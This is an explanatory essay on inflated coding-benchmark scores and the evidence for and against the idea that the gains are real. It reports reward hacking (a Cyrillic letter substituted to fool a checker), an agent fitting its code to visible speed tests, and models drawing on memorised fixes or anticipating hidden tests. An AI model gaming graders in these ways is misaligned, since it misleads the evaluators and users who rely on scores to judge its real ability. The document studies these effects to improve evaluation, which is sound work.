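# Benchmaxxing in coding evaluations: teaching to the test and the evidence from removing scaffolding

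## Coding benchmarks and the ways a score can overstate ability

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatically marked answers. AI companies use benchmarks to steer training and advertise the result. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe that press releases and company blog posts, where model builders highlight selected benchmarks, have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place for comparing models. Published coding scores have risen steeply. The best model tested in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

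"Benchmaxxing" is slang for raising a model's benchmark scores, on purpose or not, in ways that don't raise its ability on similar unseen work as much. It is hard to say how much of the rise in coding scores is due to benchmaxxing, partly because a score depends on the model, the software around it, the tasks, the grader, and which run someone chose to publish.

### One task from start to finish

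SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs there by filing issues, and programmers propose changes to the code by submitting pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

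The task django-11099 is a small fix to Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few signs. Robert Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so the pattern accepts a username ending in a newline. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead.

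*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that a model taking the benchmark gets only Grosse's report and the whole Django repository as it stood before the fix. Across SWE-bench, the average issue has 195 words and the average repository has about 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to make a change is often much of the task. The model answers with a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

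The gold patch, the fix that Django's maintainers merged, replaces `$` with `\Z` in two validators. The model has no access to this patch or to the tests used for grading. The grader applies the model's patch and runs those tests, without comparing the two patches. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the relevant test file from a later Django release, shows roughly what the tests do. They run each validator on valid names ("joe", "jean-marc") and invalid ones, including "trailingnewline" followed by a newline, and pass only if every invalid name causes an error. The old code accepts the name with the newline, so the test fails before the fix and passes after it, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The grader also runs pass-to-pass tests, a median of 51 per task, to check that the patch has not broken anything that already worked. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and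 the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

A model that copied Grosse's suggestion would pass too, because `\A` and `^` do the same thing in this pattern. Brand and Denain think an issue that contains its own solution can still be a valid test, since real bug reports often suggest a fix. That seems right for a benchmark meant to resemble maintenance work. A worse problem is that the tests come from the pull request, while the model gets only the issue. OpenAI notes that the tests for the task pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails, so a model that has seen the original patch has an advantage that programming skill can't make up for.

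SWE-bench Verified, the most often quoted subset, contains 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. About 90% of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from Django. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, uses the same format with harder tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI recommended it in place of Verified, but withdrew that recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete through a computer's command line, and its tests check the state of the machine afterwards.

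### The model and its scaffold

A language model turns text into more text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To repair a bug in a large repository, it needs other software to open files, run commands and return the results. This software is called the scaffold, or harness, and it turns the model into an agent. It includes the prompts, the tools, the loop that keeps calling the model until the job is done, and the rules for what to keep in the model's limited context. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editing tool with a built-in error checker.

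The system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, is one part of the scaffold. It can change while the tools and the loop stay the same. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent.

A published score reflects both the model and its scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another scaffold, Agentless (Brand and Denain). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) also lists less visible settings that come with the harness, such as time limits, token budgets, retries, and how infrastructure crashes are handled.

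### What the word covers

The suffix "-maxxing" comes from internet slang of the 2010s, where "looksmaxxing" meant making oneself as attractive as possible. An early use of "benchmaxxing" with a firm date is Andrew Lamb's post of 4 August 2025, which defined it as adding optimizations that "only impact benchmark results". O'Toole (2026) quoted the post in *-maxxing*, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The word may well be older, as Envisioning's glossary entry *Benchmaxxing* (2026) dates it to 2024, though without an example. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was writing of "the typical benchmaxxing process" as something readers would recognise. Wiktionary's entry *benchmaxx* labels the verb informal and derogatory.

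People use "benchmaxxing" in different senses. Lamb and Wiktionary describe something a developer does. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, a speech recognition study, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) define it by its result, as gains that come from reliance on "benchmark-specific artifacts" rather than from better transcription, whoever or whatever caused them. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, measures the shortfall against what users care about. *AI in 2025* lists hidden contamination separately from benchmaxxing as an ingredient of apparent progress. The broad sense is more useful for reading a score, since a score can be inflated as much by accident as on purpose.

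### Overfitting as a gap

Overfitting means fitting the particular items or format of a test so closely that performance on it exceeds performance on comparable new tasks. That makes it a difference between two scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{score on the public test} - \text{score on equally hard unseen tasks}$$

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 65% on unseen tasks has a gap of 15 points. When public scores rise over time, the growth in this gap shows how much of the rise is inflation. If public scores went from 40% to 80% while the gap went from 5 points to 15, then 10 of the 40 points gained are inflation and 30 are real, so there can be a large gap even when much of the progress is real.

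In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu, a programmer who writes about performance, gives a small-scale example in which the code, rather than the model, was overfitted to the tests. Coding agents easily got high scores on a fairly comprehensive suite of speed tests for pattern-matching software. On tests the agent could not see, its program ran about 2.4 times slower than the fastest general-purpose engine, even though Luu had told the agent that the program would be judged on a holdout set.

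The formula assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally hard, but the newer tasks may be harder, which would produce a gap even without overfitting. Chance alone can also produce a gap of about five percentage points when each set has 500 tasks and scores are near 80%.

Even without overfitting, a benchmark score could greatly overstate a model's ability in either of two ways. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that a naive reading of scores can overestimate how useful agents are, because patches that pass the tests may still not be good enough for maintainers to merge. This would also be true on brand-new tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) uses the term "meaning gap" for the distance between a score on fixing issues and a claim about coding in general.

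### Five ways to open a gap

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. SWE-bench is highly exposed to it because the issues and fixes are public and the underlying set of tasks dates from 2023. Contamination can happen by accident, and Heiner points out that labs take in so much text that they have to make an active effort to keep test material out. It differs from memorisation, which is a model's ability to reproduce specific benchmark content from its weights. A model may have been trained on Grosse's report once and retained nothing usable, or it may be unable to reproduce the patch but still find the bug faster because the patch was in its training data.

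A lab can exclude every test item from its training data and still train on thousands of tasks built the same way. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 issue-and-fix pairs from 37 other projects for training, and the model they trained on them, SWE-Llama, shows one way this can go wrong. In training, it was always given exactly the files that the real fix had edited. When they tested it the same way, its larger version solved 91 tasks, against 110 for Anthropic's Claude 2. When a keyword search picked the files instead, it solved 0.70% of tasks, against 1.96% for Claude 2. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that SWE-Llama did worse because it had learned to edit every file it was given, and many of the files the search picked needed no edit.

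Labs now build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks, a more recent practice that Karpathy describes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) by writing, "Training on the test set is a new art form." Lebryk and colleagues cite research on language models suggesting that this sort of training matters more than contamination. Labs choose the training data deliberately, though they may only be trying to build a better coding agent. Scores seem to be inflated more when the target is narrow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models whose training text matched one standard group of benchmarks did best on that group but fell behind on held-out tasks, while matching a diverse range of benchmarks produced broadly capable models.

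Developers can also fit the prompt or the tools to the test. For example, an instruction to leave existing function names alone might help with SWE-bench's hidden tests and matter little elsewhere. Brand and Denain warn that scaffolds optimised for SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to real work. A team can fit a prompt to the test without intending to cheat, by trying fifty changes and keeping whichever ones raise the score. Training can drift towards the test in the same way. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on how labs test models, describes benchmark numbers as the basis for every training decision, including which version to release.

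During the test, an agent may come across the known answer on the web or in the repository's history, which is called run-time retrieval. It may also satisfy the grader without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Either can happen without any person intending it. Heiner gives an example of reward hacking from outside coding, in which the checker for a story-writing task only counted how often the capital letter I appeared. One response got full marks by substituting the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter (2025) describes reward hacking and contamination as ways to solve a benchmark that do not predict real-world usefulness.

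Companies can also overstate a model's ability by choosing which results to announce. If one unchanged system's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Heiner cites a report that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. Marie found a less obvious form of selection in the model launches of September 2026, where a company's new model may get the newest harness and a long search for good settings while its rivals get older or third-party numbers. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. Selective reporting always involves someone's choice, though habit may explain it as well as any wish to mislead.

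These sources of inflation sit in different places, so a check that would expose one of them may reveal nothing about another.

| Source of the gap | Where it sits | A check that can expose it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in training data | Weights | Asking the model to recall answers | Shortening the prompt |
| Training on look-alike tasks | Weights | Tasks in a different format | Searching the training data for test items |
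| Prompt or scaffold tuned to the test | Scaffold | Running the same model in a plain scaffold | Asking the model to recall answers |
| Answers found or graders exploited | Test environment | Reading the record of what the agent did | Searching the training data for test items |
| Best run published | Announcement | A rerun by outsiders | Any inspection of the model |

Fresh tasks come closest to a general check because they directly measure the gap between score and ability. They do not identify its cause, and they can miss much of it if they share the old test's format or its grader's loopholes.

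In speech recognition, developers used to fit their systems to each benchmark by adding text clean-up steps that matched its spelling conventions, until evaluators began to use a single clean-up procedure for all benchmarks. Lebryk and colleagues argue that this only moved the fitting into the models. In one test, they check whether a model writes "Mr" on recordings from a benchmark whose transcripts abbreviate the word and "Mister" on recordings from one that spells it out. The two sound the same, so a model that switches to match must be detecting which benchmark the recording comes from, and checking only the clean-up code would not reveal this.

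## The case that rising scores are largely taught to the test

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released eighteen months earlier. It argued that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data, and no longer reflected better programming. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) extends the complaint to coding leaderboards generally, arguing that many "do not deserve that trust". Heiner attributes much of the problem to the labs' incentives and careless benchmark design.

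Two of these critics have something to gain. Heiner works for Surge, which sells evaluation work and benefits if buyers distrust cheap public benchmarks. OpenAI competes with the labs whose scores it was discounting, although it reports first seeing the signs in its own models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

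The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, which reject a correct fix for lacking a detail that the issue never mentions. The pylint task with the unannounced `get_annotation` function is an example. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For instance, sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library, but the model gets the report of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The other flawed tasks, 5.1% of those audited, had miscellaneous problems.

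In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trace such flaws to the benchmark's design. Tests written for one solution are fair only when the task is specified so tightly that any competent programmer would make the same choices, which Gorinova and colleagues think is rare in real work.

On their own, flaws like these lower scores and might do little harm to comparisons between models. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, pointed out that even with 49% of its answers wrong, a benchmark would still rank a perfect model above one that always fails, by 51% to 49%. Heiner answers this kind of reasoning by arguing that the errors may systematically favour some behaviours over others, which distorts the ranking. On SWE-bench, the obvious candidate for such a behaviour is remembering the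 original fix.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the statements that this parameter was added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model therefore passed using knowledge of what the project did next, which no programmer fixing the bug at the time could have had. This doesn't prove that it had memorised the patch, because a human expert on Django might know the same thing today. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of some of the original fixes.

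### The ceiling argument

The audit implies a rough limit on what a model could score without inside knowledge. If nobody can pass the about 82 defective tasks (59.4% of 138) without having seen the fix, a flawless programmer should pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. Heiner calls this kind of limit a "defect ceiling" and uses a figure of around 80% in his illustration.

Models have gone well past it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an outside evaluation company, with 97.0%, or 485 tasks. In all, 17 entries were above 83.6%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. It tested nearly all of the models in the same minimal scaffold, with the command line as their only tool, so scaffolds tuned by each lab can't explain the high scores.

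Even if Opus 5 solved every one of the 418 other tasks, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The strict ceiling assumes that a model without inside knowledge passes none of them, which is too harsh. If it can pass a share $g$ of them by good guessing or thorough work, the ceiling becomes

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{418 + 82g}{500}$$

If $g$ is one half, the ceiling is 91.8%, and ten leaderboard entries still exceed it. Reaching 97.0% requires a $g$ of about 82%.

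The argument therefore depends on how easily a model could guess the hidden requirements. Another commenter on Hacker News found Claude good at matching a project's style and suggested that it may predict the function names a repository would use. The pylint task makes this fairly plausible, because the test imports `get_annotation` on the same line as `get_visibility`, and a model that followed the naming habits of the surrounding code could arrive at the right name. In a later audit, OpenAI accepted that nearby code and repository conventions can often settle an ambiguity. The February audit also described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might pass some of them fairly.

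Still, 82% is a lot to get right from naming habits, which may suggest what to call a function but not that the grader will test a fix for one bug against three. Some models may also have found the original fix during the run. Memory of the fixes probably accounts for a good part of the excess, though the scores alone don't show how much.

The ceiling argument is weaker as a claim about the whole rise in scores. The flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so passing all of them from memory would account for about 16 of Opus 5's 97 points. But a model that remembers the fixes for the flawed tasks probably remembers fixes for some of the sound tasks too, where a pass from memory looks the same as a pass from skill.

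In Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the tasks that take an engineer under 15 minutes and 40% of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, solved 97% of the short tasks and all 42 of the long ones. The lack of a drop on the long tasks could mean that the model was recalling the answers, or that it had become good enough to find all 500 tasks easy.

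### The second reversal

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only five months, until its audit in July 2026. By then the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents with access to the repositories investigated each task and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken falls between these two results.

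A score above the ceiling on Pro is poor evidence of memorisation. If every broken task counts as unsolvable, the ceiling is about 70%, ten points below the best score of 80.3%. But some of the flaws help the model, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers picked this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks from the broken ones raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. A model that solved everything else would then need to pass only 15% to 20% of the remaining broken tasks to reach 80.3%, which it could do by ordinary guesswork. The comparable figure on Verified is 82%. The weak tests on Pro suggest a simpler kind of inflation, in which incomplete fixes pass and raise the score without any memorisation.

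Ganhotra sees the two reversals as part of a general pattern in which labs adopt a fixed benchmark, scores climb towards the ceiling and a newer benchmark replaces it. Replying on Hacker News to OpenAI's February announcement, a co-creator of SWE-bench described much the same cycle without alarm, writing that all benchmarks saturate eventually and that the team was already building the next ones. Rapid real progress would also produce this cycle, so the speed of the climb isn't evidence for either side.

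### Practice without the answers

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) devised a way to estimate how much a model gains from practice on tasks that resemble the test. They tested 56 base models, which are trained on general text but not tuned as assistants. They used two benchmarks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems.

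They compared models trained before and after November 2023. From around then, developers' technical reports start to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into the training text, or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the computation used to train it. The constant $c_e$ marks the point at which scores begin to rise above $r$, the score from random guessing, and $\alpha$ sets how fast they rise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same training computation. $\epsilon$ is noise. The estimated advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

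Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. Older models improved a great deal, some of them from chance level, while newer ones gained comparatively little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar data.

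To check this explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the newer models' advantage. They trained some of the older models on material relevant to the test and did not train the others. The trained group pulled ahead by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers then trained both groups further on such material, the lead disappeared again.

A further experiment counts against another possible explanation, leaked answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, where the model completes a text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, the advantage appeared. Remembered answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice itself. Practice with a question type, unlike a leaked answer, also helps with new questions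 of that type.

Newer models may still have been better than older ones. Scores still rose with training computation after all the models had practised, but the newer models' apparent advantage at the same amount of computation disappeared. Some kinds of training also add more than familiarity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models equally familiar with a set of reasoning tasks.

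The paper reports that fine-tuned versions of one mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model beforehand, and that this lead almost disappeared afterwards. But models trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept their lead.

Both studies used question-and-answer tests, and coding agents may behave differently. The closest evidence on code comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Its researchers trained models on coding benchmark tasks, and the models improved dramatically on those exact tasks. The gains often did not carry over to other benchmarks, or even to slightly different tasks in the same codebase.

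Whether such practice counts as cheating or learning depends on how far the gains carry over. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it "is not a malpractice" and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. That seems mostly right for coding. Many users want a model that can fix reported bugs in large repositories, and a model that has practised on thousands of other repositories has learned something useful to them, even if an older model could have caught up with the same practice. JetBrains' result looks more like cramming. The score becomes misleading when the skill doesn't extend beyond the test, or when a company presents skill at one kind of task as skill at programming in general.

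### Incentives and the Llama 4 case

Heiner argues that labs chase these scores partly because buyers treat a benchmark's popularity as a sign of its quality. Judging quality takes time and expertise, while anyone can recognise a popular leaderboard. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Good tests are also expensive. In Heiner's hypothetical budget, 1,000 coding tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to write would cost $15 million, and replacing a third of them would cost $5 million a year. Reusing public bug reports is far cheaper, but labs' training data is likely to contain them.

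The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed records covering two million of its head-to-head votes and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release in April 2025, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic labs.

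Singh and colleagues tested how much selection alone can raise a score by entering two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Private testing also gives a company users' prompts, which it can train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

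Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Llama 4 gained. Evidence that Meta presented the model misleadingly later came from inside the company. In a Financial Times interview summarised in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He was founding a rival company, but his admission is specific.

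The Arena ranks chatbots by popular vote, so this case shows what the incentives can lead a company to do, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem is in coding. The coding evidence that Marie collected is milder. Four of the models launched in September 2026 scored between 67.4% and 75.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and uneven testing conditions may affect their ranking as much as differences between the models do.

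### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leakage and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also report a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

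Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for its predecessor, but didn't disclose what the test contained or how it had been vetted. On public benchmarks, labs now mention possible memorisation in footnotes but still report the headline scores.

OpenAI's audits fall short of the proposal because OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged to be broken. With those labels for Verified, anyone could score Opus 5 separately on the 82 flawed tasks and the other 418. Engineers could then judge, for each flawed task it passed, whether a careful programmer could have worked out the hidden requirement. A public list of hidden requirements could end up in the training data of later models. Publishing only the list of broken tasks would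 carry less of that risk and would still let outsiders calculate the second score.

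## The case that the gains are mostly real

People who think the gains are mostly real can accept everything OpenAI found about broken tasks and memorized fixes. They dispute how much the gap between public scores and scores on unseen work has grown, and argue that it has grown far less than the public scores.

### Rebuilding the test in image recognition

Image recognition researchers had the same worry in the 2010s. They had spent years tuning models against the same 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, so some of the progress might have come from fitting those particular photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them.

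Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a new version of the ImageNet test, and by 3 to 15 points on a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. If reusing the old test had caused overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the longest time to adapt to the old photographs. The drop was no larger for newer models, so it could not explain the rise in scores.

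Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) supported this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed with the label. Only a few workers saw each photograph, so some ambiguous ones got in by chance. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

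Kaggle competitions offer a similar check. Competitors can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the hidden test data, but the final ranking depends on another part, which Kaggle uses only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

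Reuse probably did so little harm because a score reveals very little about a test. A developer who submits a model learns one number, and can exploit it only by keeping whatever changes happen to raise it. Suppose 1,000 equally good models, each with true accuracy $p$, take a test of $n$ questions, and their errors are independent. The luckiest model will beat its true accuracy by about

$$3.2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

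With $p$ at 80%, that is about 0.6 points on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that real models also tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 models offer far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to get lucky.

These results are less reassuring about coding models. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same formula gives nearly 6 points. More importantly, the ImageNet researchers did not train on the test photographs or their labels, so information about the test reached their models only through scores. A language model's web training data may include both Grosse's bug report and Django's fix for it. Training on the fix once can give the model more information about that task than thousands of scores could. The older studies are therefore good evidence that repeated tuning and selection do limited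 harm on a large test, but they provide very little evidence about contamination.

### Benchmarks that rise together

If labs were fitting their models to one popular benchmark, its scores should pull away from the others. For the most part they haven't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress:

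$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each model gets only one capability number, yet the equation fits scores on dozens of benchmarks reasonably well.

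Burnham (2025), also of Epoch AI, reached a similar result by another method in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The largest pattern in the scores was that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The second largest pattern set apart models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most.

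Benchmark scores share a common factor, so a model that had memorised SWE-bench and learned nothing else would score far higher there than its other results predict. *How good is Mythos?* contains a check of roughly this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The model was a month or two ahead of the trend on many good benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The extra lead on SWE-bench Pro could come from memorisation, which the analysis mentions as a concern, or from a real strength in coding, but it is small compared with the progress that the other benchmarks also show.

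The common factor can't exclude preparation for many tests at once. Suppose that $C_m$ is really the sum of two things, a model's ability $A_m$ and its general familiarity with tests $T_m$:

$$C_m = A_m + T_m$$

The scores reveal only the sum. If a lab practises for every major benchmark, all the scores rise together and the equation fits just as well. Burnham also asks whether skills generalise very well or developers are targeting all the benchmarks at once. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on multiple-choice tests, practice with one question format raised scores on several tests that used it, which suggests that the second explanation is plausible. Epoch AI also found that the measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have explicitly targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be marked automatically.

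Better evidence comes from tasks that labs have had less reason to train their models on. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 new tasks written by professional engineers. The agents had to answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does) rather than fix bugs. A screen of the test-writing and refactoring answers found no clear sign of leaked solutions.

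Newer models still did better. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 solved 41.9% of the tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 34.9%. In a minimal scaffold, they solved 38.9% and 31.8%, so the lead was about 7 points either way. Anthropic measured a 10.9-point gap between the same two models on SWE-bench Pro. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, but much of the improvement seems to have carried over to a different kind of work.

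The next large gain, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, also appeared on many tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports gains of 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 9.8 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. On FrontierCode, which Cognition runs and scores itself, the gain was 6.9 points. On FrontierBench, a set of difficult command-line tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering, the score rose from 21.1% to 43.3%.

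Scores don't always move together, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 80% for Fable 5. On DeepSWE, however, the score fell from 69.7% to 67.4%. Anthropic says that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests rejected solutions that were more thorough than the reference answer. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, but OpenAI found the same kind of flaw in SWE-bench. DeepSWE also has only 113 tasks, so the drop may just be noise. On a new benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%.

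### Anthropic's memorisation screen

Anthropic published a more direct check for contamination in its system card for Mythos Preview. The company tries to remove benchmark material from its training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. On one task, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then finally produced a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch.

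To find such cases, Anthropic had another Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch drew on memory. This auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told it to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A rule-based check also flagged long stretches of matching comments.

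Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by the new model and its predecessors, and flagged a task if any attempt by any model looked suspicious. It then removed the flagged tasks and rescored all the models on the rest. At its main threshold, a probability of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. The new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead on all tasks | Smallest possible lead without flagged tasks |
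|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

The last column subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead. The lead remained substantial at every threshold Anthropic tried. Copying that left visible traces therefore explains only a small part of the improvement over Opus 4.6.

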